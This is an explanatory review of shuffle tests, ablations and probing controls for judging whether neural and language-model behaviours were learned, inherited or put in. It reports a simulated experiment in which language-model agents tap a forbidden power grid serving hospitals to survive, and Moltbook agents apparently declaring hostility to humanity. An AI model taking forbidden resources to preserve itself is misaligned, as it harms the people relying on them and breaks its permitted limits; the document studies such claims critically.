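# Shuffle and ablation controls for testing whether a neural system's behaviour was learned or put in

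## What does it mean to say that a behaviour was learned and not put in?

Researchers use two kinds of control experiment, shuffle tests and ablation tests, to check claims that a neural system has developed some property on its own, such as an emotion-like state, ethical restraint, or the ability to monitor itself. A shuffle test scrambles a pairing or an order that the claim depends on, while an ablation test removes a part that it depends on. The systems range from small networks with a single task to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next word across huge amounts of human writing.

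In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) make a typical claim. They put four language-model agents into a simulated world where each needs power to survive. An agent can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. They gave some agents a "guilt" variable and a "satisfaction" variable. Guilt rises whenever an agent taps the grid, and above a threshold the program adds to the agent's input a first-person sentence reporting strong guilt and an impulse to make amends. These agents tapped the grid far less, and Mohammadi and Yavari call the result "emergent ethical self-regulation".

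The drop in tapping fits more than one explanation. Perhaps the agents now regulate themselves. Or perhaps a language model whose input contains a confession of guilt simply continues as a guilty character in a story would, especially since the prompt had already told every agent that tapping the grid was a major ethical violation. The second explanation is a null hypothesis, meaning an account of the behaviour that does without the claimed property. To choose between the two, one needs a control group for which the null hypothesis makes a definite prediction. It might consist of agents that get the same sentence with no variable behind it. If they hold back just as much, the variable explains nothing. (Mohammadi and Yavari did run some comparisons, which a later section takes up.)

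Early research on ape language shows how a field can go wrong without such comparisons. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her observers wrote down the impressive moments but did not ask how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without knowing it. The trainer of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had similarly cued the animal with his breathing. Terrace also proposed the missing null hypothesis, that Nim signed more or less at random for food until the food came. The guilt experiment has the same difficulty, although its cue is an explicit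 sentence in the input.

It helps to distinguish three possible origins of a property. Makers or users have *injected* a property if they put it into the system through a label, a prompt, a fixed rule or a purpose-built module. A system has *learned* a property if it acquired it in training on a task whose specification did not name that property. It has *inherited* a property if it acquired it in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, from human text that already displays the property. People often report inheritance as learning because it also happens during training. For example, a language model that apologises after doing harm has been pretrained on text containing a very large number of human apologies.

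### Ways in

The simplest way to put a property into a system is to name it. Mohammadi and Yavari say they call their two variables "Cortisol" and "Endorphin" for convenience. These names have no effect inside the code, where "counter A" would work as well. But if a name appears in the text the model receives, it can change the model's behaviour, because people associate cortisol with stress in their writing.

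A purpose-built module goes much further than a name. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, designs a complete controller with emotion-like states, in order to ask whether one can build such a thing while leaving out the features that major theories associate with consciousness. He rules out mere mimicry, such as a variable that someone has arbitrarily named "fear"; the states have to do work. His example is an agent moving through a crowd. At each step the controller sorts what it observes into a category ("moderately crowded"), then computes how far the agent's needs, for company and for independence, are from being met. A formula converts those gaps into affect: a valence between −1 and 1 and an intensity between 0 and 1 for each of two feelings (lonely-like and crowded-like), a level of arousal, and a set of drives. Meanwhile the controller retrieves similar past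 episodes from memory and averages the affect stored with them. Each broad policy, such as "approach" or "flee", then gets a score

$$h = \alpha_n h^{\text{need}} + \alpha_m h^{\text{mem}} + \alpha_a h^{\text{aff}}$$

where the three terms are the recommendations from current needs, from memory and from the combined affect, and the α's are weights. The controller turns the scores into probabilities, with arousal setting how strongly the best score dominates. After acting, it compares the outcome with the needs and stores the episode.

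The designer chose this agent's needs, its feelings and how one leads to the other, so it is not a discovery if the agent approaches other people when it is "lonely". The agent does acquire the content of its memory for itself. Several bad episodes in one kind of crowd will affect its next encounter with a similar crowd. So even in the clearest case of built-in behaviour, a particular association can come from experience, though the capacity to form it came from the designer.

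Prompts are harder to keep track of, because both users and makers write them. In January 2026 a forum for AI agents called Moltbook opened, and its agents soon seemed to be founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of the posts. The software behind the agents wakes them on a regular cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person telling it to post will break that rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% irregular (above 1.0). None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li checked the method using a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which operators had to log their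 agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

Timing is indirect evidence, and Li found no association between it and either promotional wording or the account owner's profile. Even if no human asked for a regularly timed post, it could still express a character that a human wrote, because every agent ran on a personality file. The platform also had a file suggesting what agents might do. Li traces one of the six phenomena to the platform's design, so that phenomenon was put in through the environment.

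A dispute over whether language models can form social conventions involves fixed rules, stated payoffs and pretraining text. In the disputed experiment, the program pairs agents at random and each picks a symbol. Both gain 100 points if the symbols match and lose 50 if they differ. Over many rounds, the whole population settles on one symbol. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that after a match the code cuts an agent's list of options down to the matching symbol, which makes agreement more likely in later rounds. Their larger objection is that the agents might be reproducing what the literature reports about such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most of the models' answers recognised a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

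Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that all the models they asked took the game to have two players. In a population, an agent that locked in its first success would obstruct general agreement, since different pairs start with different symbols. They add that a small committed minority can overturn a settled convention, and that populations of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sometimes abandoned their convention without such a minority. We would expect neither if the models were following a memorised script that ends in stable agreement. Different behaviours in one experiment can easily have different origins, and the reply is convincing about how the population develops but less so about the habit of repeating a success, which Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves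 regard as a natural inference from a prompt that rewards local agreement.

In that game the payoffs are only words in a prompt. When a reward is used to train the system, whether restraint counts as learned depends on what is rewarded. If the system is rewarded for leaving the grid alone, restraint is part of the task and does not count as learned in the sense used here. It can count as learned if the system is rewarded for staying alive and acquires restraint because it happens to help. A behaviour can also be put in through the architecture, the layout of a network before any training, and the obvious control for this is an untrained copy of the network.

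### Present, used, and from where

A claim that a system "developed" a property usually involves three questions, which are whether the property is present, whether the system uses it, and where it came from. Borotschnig's controller shows why these need separate answers. Arousal is present in the controller, since anyone can read off its value, and the controller uses it, since the value affects which policy wins, but it came from the designer. If we added a module that printed "fear = 0.8" on a screen, with no path from the text back to the controls, the report would also be present and come from the designer, but no decision would depend on it.

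Researchers can mistake evidence that a model has knowledge of a game for evidence that an agent uses that knowledge while playing. When Barrie and Törnberg asked models about the coordination game, the answers showed that the models had the knowledge. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a model may be able to identify the game and still respond to the prompt literally, though they concede that this is hard to test conclusively.

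### What "emergent" can mean

The word "emergent" tends to blur the same questions because it has several meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) finds that some authors use it for any ability the model wasn't explicitly trained to have, such as analogical or legal reasoning. This sense, *not specified by the designer*, is the closest to "learned", but it also covers abilities inherited from the training data. For example, a language model's training text contains many examples of legal reasoning by lawyers, even though nobody set out to train the model in it.

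A second sense of "emergent" concerns model size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the definition most used in the academic literature, which counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the trend among the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For three-digit addition, a standard example, Krakauer and colleagues give accuracies of 1% for a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Some of these jumps become gradual improvements when the scoring gives partial credit, though how generally this holds is in dispute. Either way, a jump with scale does not establish where the ability came from.

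Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter criterion, which does not depend on size. A system's behaviour is emergent, on their account, only if the parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. They call this *synergy*. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the total information splits into four non-negative pieces:

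$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Red is the information that X₁ and X₂ both carry, Un₁ is the information that only X₁ carries, Un₂ is the information that only X₂ carries, and Syn is the information that only the pair carries together. X₁ alone carries Red + Un₁, and X₂ alone carries Red + Un₂.

The exclusive-or of two bits is an example of pure synergy. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the first coin still has even odds on Y, so that coin carries no information about Y. This means Red + Un₁ = 0, and both terms must be zero. Un₂ is zero for the same reason. Someone who sees both coins knows Y for certain, which is one full bit of information, and all of it must be synergy. If Y is instead 1 only when both coins are heads, seeing one coin gives some information about Y, so only part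 of the total is synergy. Riedl and Rosas calculate that 0.311 of the 0.811 bits are synergistic on the measure they use.

The synergy criterion for emergence does not distinguish learned behaviour from behaviour that was put in. An exclusive-or gate meets it perfectly, even though its designer specified it completely and it owes nothing to scale. The same mismatch appears in a less artificial setting, an experiment by Riedl in which ten language-model agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Tests for synergy over time came out positive. In one condition the agents also took on stable, differing roles because the experimenter had given them personas. The group still counts as emergent, although those roles were put in. Conversely, if a network acquires a property that nobody specified and every unit carries a full copy of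 it, the property is learned but has zero synergy.

Any verdict also depends on what one counts as a part. If one treats the two coins as a single part, the synergy disappears because there is no longer a pair. Riedl and Rosas accept this limit and ask researchers to justify their choice of parts and outcome and to try at least one alternative.

### Shuffling and removing

A shuffle test keeps the parts of an experiment but breaks a link between them. In the guilt experiment, one could keep the number and wording of the guilt sentences but assign them to random turns, so that guilt no longer follows a transgression. If the agents restrain themselves just as much, their restraint does not depend on that timing. The conclusion depends on what the shuffle preserves and what it destroys, and Riedl and Rosas want authors to state both whenever they compare a measured synergy with a randomised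 baseline.

An ablation test removes part of a system to see whether a behaviour depends on it. If the tapping returns when the guilt variable is removed, the variable was helping to restrain it. That result would hardly settle where the restraint came from, since the variable's makers built it for that purpose. Riedl and Rosas review a study of language models that tested use and origin separately. The study ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, by how synergistic their activity was. Knocking out the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than knocking out the redundant ones, which is evidence that the models use them. Untrained networks lacked the synergistic core, so the architecture alone is not enough to produce it. This comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible.

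### A matter of degree

Every trained system depends on choices its makers made. Krakauer and colleagues contrast language models with a quartz crystal, whose electrical response to pressure was never the target of any design or learning. Language models, like organisms and economies, draw their structure from a complex environment, but people selected the environment for the models. People chose the text, the reward and the layout of the network. If "learned" meant that nobody outside had contributed anything, no neural network's behaviour would count as learned.

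Specifications vary in how closely they describe the behaviour. An agent that apologises after its input includes a report of an impulse to make amends has added very little. An agent rewarded in training for leaving the grid alone has had to work out how to do so, but was given the goal. An agent trained only to survive, which comes to avoid the grid because other agents retaliate, has added more, although someone still decided that retaliation should be possible. Similarly, Barrie and Törnberg point to research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook equilibrium in coordination games, and we would not conclude from this that the students had learned nothing. The claim that a neural system learned a behaviour becomes testable once researchers list what they specified, because a control condition can change each item on the list.

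## How does a shuffle test work, and when does it mislead?

Suppose a researcher runs the guilt experiment eight times, and in four of the runs, chosen at random, the program adds guilt sentences to the agents' input. In this invented example, the agents tap the forbidden grid 2, 3, 4 and 6 times in the runs with the sentences, and 5, 8, 9 and 11 times in the runs without. The means are 3.75 and 8.25. But the number of taps would vary between runs even if the sentences had no effect, and the runs with fewer taps could have landed in the same group by luck. A shuffle test measures how often luck alone would produce a drop at least this large.

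### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a statistic, a single number that grows with the strength of the claimed effect. Here it is the difference between the two means, 4.5 taps. She then chooses what to permute, in this case the labels "with sentences" and "without". She reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the sentences make no difference, each run would have produced the same number of taps under either label, so every reassignment is as likely as the real one. The p-value is the share of arrangements that do at least as well as the real arrangement:

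$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The p-value from a shuffle test is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that match or beat the real value. The added ones count the real arrangement, which the null hypothesis also allows. Without them, someone who ran 200 shuffles and saw none reach the real value would report p = 0, although the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can support is 1/201.

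With only eight runs, the researcher can list every arrangement. There are 70 ways to choose which four runs carry the label "with sentences". Only two give a drop of 4.5 taps or more: the real one and the one that swaps the run with 6 taps for the run with 5. So p = 2/70, or about 0.029. If the two groups had not overlapped, p would have been 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest one-sided value possible with eight runs split evenly. If she would also have reported a rise in tapping as a finding, she has to double the p-value. Six runs split evenly have only 20 arrangements, so p can never fall below 0.05. Drawing thousands of random shuffles does not lower the limit for eight runs, because about one shuffle in 70 will reproduce the real assignment.

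A single shuffle is not enough. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught simple learners invented words for categories of images, then gave the images random labels as a control. Guessing among three words gives an accuracy of about 0.33, but the first random labelling gave 0.55, which made it seem as if the learner could name images without any real link between word and image. Vera then ran 100 more scrambles, whose mean accuracy was 0.34, and none exceeded 0.55.

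### Each shuffle has its own null hypothesis

Permuting the labels of whole runs tests whether the sentences change the amount of tapping. Testing whether their timing matters requires the shuffle of turns described earlier. The two tests can easily give different results. If guilt sentences calm the agents wherever they occur, permuting run labels will give a small p-value and shuffling turns will give a large one. A claim that guilt regulates behaviour from moment to moment needs a small p-value from the shuffle of turns.

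| Items permuted | Destroys | Preserves | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition labels on whole runs | The link between condition and outcome | Everything inside each run, and the number of runs per condition | The condition makes no difference |
| Time order within one series | Trends, persistence from step to step, and alignment with every other series | The set of values, and so the mean and spread | The steps are independent of one another and of the other series |
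| Signal-to-state pairing (one run's signal set against another run's states) | The match between a signal and the states it accompanied | Both series whole, with their drifts, and anything common to all runs | The signal carries no information specific to its own run |
| Agent identity (agents swapped within each round) | Who did what from one round to the next | Each round's set of actions and their total | The agents are interchangeable |

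All four rows describe operations on recorded data, so a small p-value establishes an association. A later section covers a different experiment, in which the researcher feeds a scrambled or replayed signal to an agent while it runs.

### Exchangeability and slow signals

The p-value is valid only if the permuted items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them would be equally likely if the null hypothesis were true. Random assignment guarantees this for the eight runs. Suppose instead that the researcher did the four runs with guilt sentences in one week and the other four in the next, and that the provider updated the model in between. The labels would then track the week as well as the sentences. A small p-value would still be evidence that the groups differ, but the update could have caused the difference.

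A shuffle test assumes that the steps could have come in any order, and this assumption fails most often when a signal changes slowly. An agent's guilt level at step 501, for example, is usually close to its level at step 500. Shuffling the steps produces series that jump about in a way the real one never would.

The size of the error is easy to work out for a standard case. Take two series of 1,000 steps that have nothing to do with each other, and let each have a lag-one correlation of 0.95, meaning that each value correlates at 0.95 with the next. Let that correlation fade geometrically, so that it is 0.95ᵏ at a distance of k steps. For long series, the variance of the chance correlation r between the two is approximately

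$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+0.95^2}{1-0.95^2}$$

where N is the number of steps and ρ(k) is a series' correlation with itself k steps later. The last fraction is about 19.5, so the 1,000 steps are worth only about 51 independent observations. Chance correlations therefore have a spread (standard deviation) of about 1/√51, or 0.14. If the researcher shuffles the time steps of one series, the shuffled copies behave like 1,000 independent observations, and their correlations have a spread of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. A correlation of 0.2 between unrelated series is unremarkable, but it would beat practically every shuffle. At the usual 5% threshold, roughly two in three unrelated pairs would pass as related.

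Something similar happens with real recordings. In a satirical demonstration in 2021, Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Statisticians call such results nonsense correlations.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how often standard methods report such correlations as significant. He simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, gave their firing rates slow random drifts, and generated a behavioural variable separately, so that no true relationship existed. The variable was either a label that switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials or another drifting signal. He then used linear regression to predict the variable from the neurons. The ordinary significance test gave a positive result in all 1,000 simulations, because by chance some neurons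 had changed their rate at about the same time as the variable.

Testing the prediction on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, did not reliably prevent false positives. When Harris held out random trials, the unrelated neurons improved the prediction in 100% of simulations, because each held-out trial had close neighbours in the training data. Holding out continuous stretches reduced this rate to 54% for the switching label and 92% for the drifting signal. Predicting only later trials from earlier ones reduced it to 1% for the switching label, but only to 61% for the drifting signal. So high held-out accuracy does not by itself show that a network's activity carries information about a slowly changing state.

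### Repairs and their limits

Harris bases his repairs on a definition of correlation in which two time series are correlated if their relationship holds across repeats of the whole experiment, not just from moment to moment within a single session. The natural unit to permute or redraw is therefore the complete history of a session.

If the experimenter generated one of the series at random, she can generate more series from the same random process and check whether the neural activity predicts them as well as it predicts the real one. Harris calls this the pseudosession method. In his simulations, it gave evenly spread p-values when there was no relationship and very small ones when there was. It is the only one of his methods that can support a causal conclusion, because the experimenter controlled the random series.

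For variables the experimenter doesn't control, such as a subject's choices or an agent's guilt level, Harris recommends swapping whole sessions. The analyst adds up the association between each session's neural activity and its own behaviour, then compares this total with the totals from pairing each session's activity with another session's behaviour. Every series keeps its own drift, and any trend common to all sessions also appears in the swapped pairings. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which have 120 possible pairings. Four have only 24, so even a perfect result would only just pass the 5% threshold. The method can still pick up an uninteresting common cause. If the recordings and the animal's performance both get worse from one session to the next, activity will match behaviour within sessions for that reason alone.

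Researchers can rerun an artificial agent from a new random seed far more easily than they can repeat a session with a mouse, so they have little excuse for relying on a single long run. The weaker fixes below are mainly useful when only one run exists.

Harris's linear shift method slides the two series against each other. The analyst takes the middle 162 of 200 trials from one series and compares them with the simultaneous stretch of the other, then with the 38 stretches that start up to 19 trials earlier or later. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the simultaneous stretch gives the strongest association of all 39. Because the stretches are not exchangeable, Harris can guarantee only a p-value of 1/20, rather than the 1/39 that exchangeability would justify. In his simulations, the test gave false positives in under 3% of cases and detected a genuine relationship in 100%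 of cases for the switching label and 89% for the drifting signal.

The guarantee requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. An agent that is still learning breaks this condition, because its behaviour changes systematically during the recording.

Circular shifts avoid throwing data away by moving the end of the series round to the beginning. But unless the first and last values agree, the join creates a sudden jump that the real series does not have. The shifted copies predict worse because of the jump, so the real data look better than they should. Harris found many more false positives with circular shifts than with linear ones. Phase randomisation, which keeps the strength of each frequency in a signal but scrambles the timing, also did badly, because it forces the end of the series to meet the beginning and adds fast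 fluctuations throughout. Removing the trend first also failed in his simulations, because the simple model he used for the drifts did not fit them exactly.

A block shuffle cuts a series into blocks and permutes them. This preserves persistence within blocks but breaks it between them, so the blocks have to be long compared with the time over which the signal stays correlated with itself. If the lag-one correlation is 0.95, the correlation between a series and its earlier values takes about 58 steps to fall to 0.05. Blocks of 100 steps would be reasonable, and a series of 1,000 steps would yield ten of them. Blocks of five steps would be little better than shuffling single steps. No block length corrects for a trend that runs through the whole recording, because the blocks are then not exchangeable.

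A shuffle test can also mislead when the signal depends on what the subject has just done. In the guilt experiment, for example, the sentence appears because the agent tapped the grid, so moving the sentences to other turns would create a history that the program could never have produced. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes conditional randomisation, which holds fixed whatever the signal depended on and redraws only the part that was random. In the guilt experiment the taps and the threshold determine everything, so there is nothing to redraw. A researcher could add randomness by tossing a coin each time a sentence was due and withholding the sentence on tails. If the sentences have no effect, the agent would have behaved the same way whatever the coin did, so the researcher can redo the tosses in the analysis as often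 as she likes.

### Patterns in a whole population

The same problem arises when the claim is about the joint activity of many units. Neuroscientists recording from the motor cortex have reported that population activity, plotted in a few dimensions, traces out rotations. These rotations might reflect how the circuit computes, or they might follow from simpler facts, such as that firing rates change smoothly, that neurons resemble one another, and that similar movements produce similar activity. Shuffling the time steps would not distinguish between these explanations, because it destroys the smoothness as well as the rotation.

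An analyst who looks for a specific pattern in a large and complex data set can often find it by chance, as *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains. Elsayed and Cunningham therefore developed a control that generates artificial data sets with the same means as the real one and the same correlations across time, neurons and conditions. If the measure of rotation is higher for the real data than for the artificial data, the rotation is more than a by-product of those features.

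The artificial data are draws from a probability distribution, so this is not literally a shuffle, but the logic is the same. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the construction. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* arranges the recording in a three-way table of times, neural dimensions and stimuli, and looks for the distribution P over artificial tables S that is as random as possible while matching the real table on average:

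$$\max_{P}\; -\!\int P(S)\log P(S)\,dS \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\mu]=M,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\Lambda_T]=\Sigma_T,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\Lambda_K]=\Sigma_K,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\Lambda_C]=\Sigma_C$$

M denotes the means of the real table, and the Σ's denote its covariances across times (T), neural dimensions (K) and stimuli (C); μ and the Λ's are the same quantities in the artificial table. The analyst can impose the constraints one at a time. If a pattern is stronger in the real table than in artificial data matched only on time, but not stronger than in data matched on both time and neural dimensions, it follows from smoothness over time combined with the way the neurons vary together.

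The method controls only for the features that the analyst lists. It also needs many signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used it on neural recordings. The plan was to test limb movements and muscle activity the same way, but these had far fewer signals. When the analysis kept only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals, the rotations in the neural data stopped being significant too. A null result from a few signals is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is absent, including in trained networks with few units.

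### Shuffles that destroy too little

A shuffle that destroys too much makes the real result look special when it is not. If the shuffle destroys too little, part of the claimed link survives in the control condition, which shrinks the difference between the real and shuffled results and can hide a real effect.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. The study gave six language-model agents one passage each from a set of question-answering problems. Two of the agents always held the relevant evidence and the other four held distracting passages, but the agents weren't told which of them had the evidence. After giving a first answer, each agent had three chances to read a peer's answer and revise its own. A selection rule chose the peer based on a running record of how useful each peer had been to that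 agent.

After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues saved these records and ran another 40 from three different starts. A cold start had empty records. A warm start had the saved records under the right names. A shuffled start had the same records, but each agent's record of each of its five peers carried a different peer's name. The shuffled start is the important control for the claim that agents benefit from remembering who was useful, because it keeps the amount of past experience and removes only its link to individuals.

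The shuffle did not remove all of that link. A record about one evidence holder could move to the other, where it was still good advice. Six agents each had two records about evidence holders in each of 12 repetitions of the experiment, for a total of 144. After the shuffle, 47 of these (32.6%) were still attached to an evidence holder. Of those 47, 24 were records that evidence holders kept on themselves, which the shuffle left in place by design, and the other 23 had moved from one evidence holder to the other.

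The main measure was regret, the reward an agent gave up by not choosing the peer who turned out best in hindsight. With the model Qwen3-32B, warm starts had 7.4% less regret than shuffled starts (95% interval 2.5 to 12.3), and shuffled starts did no better than cold ones. Chu and colleagues describe the shuffle as a partial disruption, and many useful records survived it, so the evidence that the names matter is stronger than it looks. With Gemma-4-31B-it the reduction was 4.7%, but the interval ran from a reduction of 11.2% to an increase of 1.8%. Because the shuffle was partial, this result does not establish that the names were irrelevant to Gemma. A stricter version would move every record about another evidence holder to an agent with a distracting passage. Neither model's final answers were measurably more accurate after a warm start than after a shuffled one, so any benefit was confined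 to the choice of whom to consult.

One of Vera's controls went wrong in a less obvious way. It applied a fixed permutation to the link between images and their representations, and accuracy fell to exactly zero. As Vera notes, the permutation had exchanged the three words in a cycle, so the learner was consistently wrong, but the structure it had learned was intact under different names. If it had lost all information, it should still have guessed correctly a third of the time. A statistic that ignored the names and measured only how well the words sorted the images would have shown no damage.

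### A test of coordination among language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses several of these shuffles to support a claim of emergence. In its experiment, ten agents, all copies of one model, try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each guesses from 0 to 50 without seeing the other guesses or knowing the size of the group. If they all react to the feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when some members adjust and others hold still.

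Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told the agents to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback left open. The second prompt added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and also told each agent to think about what the others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

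One of the main statistics compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents predict it:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

V is the group's error in a round, X_k is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target, and I is the information one quantity carries about another. A positive S suggests synergy, but short series inflate such estimates. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swapped agents within a round to break their identities, and another reordered the rounds.

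Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this statistic, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but when Riedl combined the p-values of all 600 groups by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, the joint p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. These results can both be true if most groups are a little above the middle of their own shuffled distribution and very few are beyond it. A small but widespread effect would produce this pattern, but so would a null distribution that is slightly too low in every group, because pooling 600 groups magnifies a constant error just as it would a constant effect. On a second statistic, which measures synergy between pairs of agents, 32% of groups were individually significant. The share was lowest, at 18%, among the groups whose prompt asked them to complement one another.

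The test's meaning therefore depends a good deal on what the shuffle of rounds preserves, and Riedl describes the shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts the agents' series in time, which keeps each agent's own dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it moves short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps their alignment within a block but breaks up each agent's longer-run behaviour. Only the first version represents agents acting independently. Under the second, ten agents independently carrying out binary searches could still score above the null distribution, because the shuffle would scramble their searches too. It would also disrupt too few of the one-round transitions, leaving half of them intact if the blocks were two rounds long, as they were in Riedl's robustness checks.

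To account for common trends, Riedl tried two further corrections. One removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses. The other subtracted the behaviour of a simulated group whose members performed binary search mechanically and could not coordinate. With the guesses sorted into three bins, the pairwise statistic gave opposite results under the two corrections. After the straight-line correction, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy and the groups told to complement one another did not (p = 0.991). After the binary-search correction, only the groups told to complement one another had significant synergy (p = 0.025, compared with 0.999 for the plain groups and 0.896 for the persona groups). Riedl prefers the binary-search correction and attributes the failure under the straight-line correction to sparse data. His preference is reasonable because every prompt included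 an instruction to use binary search, and a null hypothesis for this game ought to include it, but the positive result is then a modest p-value from one of many analyses.

Another of Riedl's measures separates the prompts more clearly. It estimates how much any three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error. After correction for trends, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive in the groups told to complement one another (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so this comparison does not depend on delicate assumptions about time series and is good evidence that the prompt caused the coordination.

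That same evidence is evidence against the agents having developed the coordination on their own. The prompt asked for complementary adjustments, and the groups that received it made them, so the disposition was injected by the definitions used here. This is compatible with Riedl's main claim, that designers can steer a collection of agents into acting as a collective. The models' weights did not change during the game, so any skill the agents had at anticipating others was inherited from pretraining. The plain groups were not asked to coordinate, and the evidence that they did is weakest under the null hypothesis that best fits the game.

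There is also little sign that the coordination helped. Groups' success rates in hitting the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl did find that groups with both high synergy and high redundancy (information that several agents share) succeeded more often. He also estimated that the third prompt had a small indirect benefit through synergy (p = 0.053).

The prompts left open who would guess high and who would guess low. Riedl found stable differences of this kind between agents in many groups, and more of them when the agents had personas. To find out where a particular division of roles came from, one could give the same ten personas to many groups. If the quantum engineer guessed low in all of them, his role would come from his description. If he guessed low in some groups and high in others, it would depend on how play had gone in each group.

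## Does reading a property from a network's activity show that the network learned it?

The shuffle tests described so far mostly use records of what agents did. Researchers can also look inside a network, often with a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to read a property from the network's internal activity. In the guilt experiment, they might train a probe to detect from the language model's activity whether the agent has just tapped the forbidden grid. Even if the probe were right 95% of the time, that would not by itself show that the model had developed a representation of its own wrongdoing.

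Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the usual procedure, which involves two separate rounds of training. Someone has already trained the network on its own task, and the researcher leaves its weights alone from then on. She runs many inputs through it and records the activity at one layer, which gives a list of numbers z for each input. She labels each input according to whether it has the property, fits the probe to most of the labelled records, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

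$$p(\text{property} \mid z) = \sigma(w^{\top}z + b)$$

The researcher fits only the weights w and the constant b. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A more flexible probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers.

A probe can be highly accurate for several reasons. The network may have learned to represent the property during training. The probe may have learned to work the property out itself, since it received labelled examples and the network did not. Or the property may be obvious from the input, and the network has passed it along. In the guilt experiment, the program writes a confession into the agent's input once guilt is high, so a probe that picked up traces of the word "guilt" could do well on any network that preserves its input.

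### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a second task that the network could not have learned, to measure the probe's own contribution. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers reflecting its context. They trained probes on about 40,000 hand-labelled English sentences to predict from these numbers which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

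The control task uses the same sentences and 45 tags but assigns each distinct word a tag at random. If "cat" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the training and test sentences has that tag. The assignments are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by learning the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

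A linear probe was right about 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Accuracy on real tags barely distinguishes the two probes, but the second can learn an arbitrary dictionary so well that it needs little help from whatever ELMo has learned about grammar. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy was still 97.2% on the real tags and fell to 80.6% on the random ones. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random units during training, did not improve selectivity, which was 4.1.

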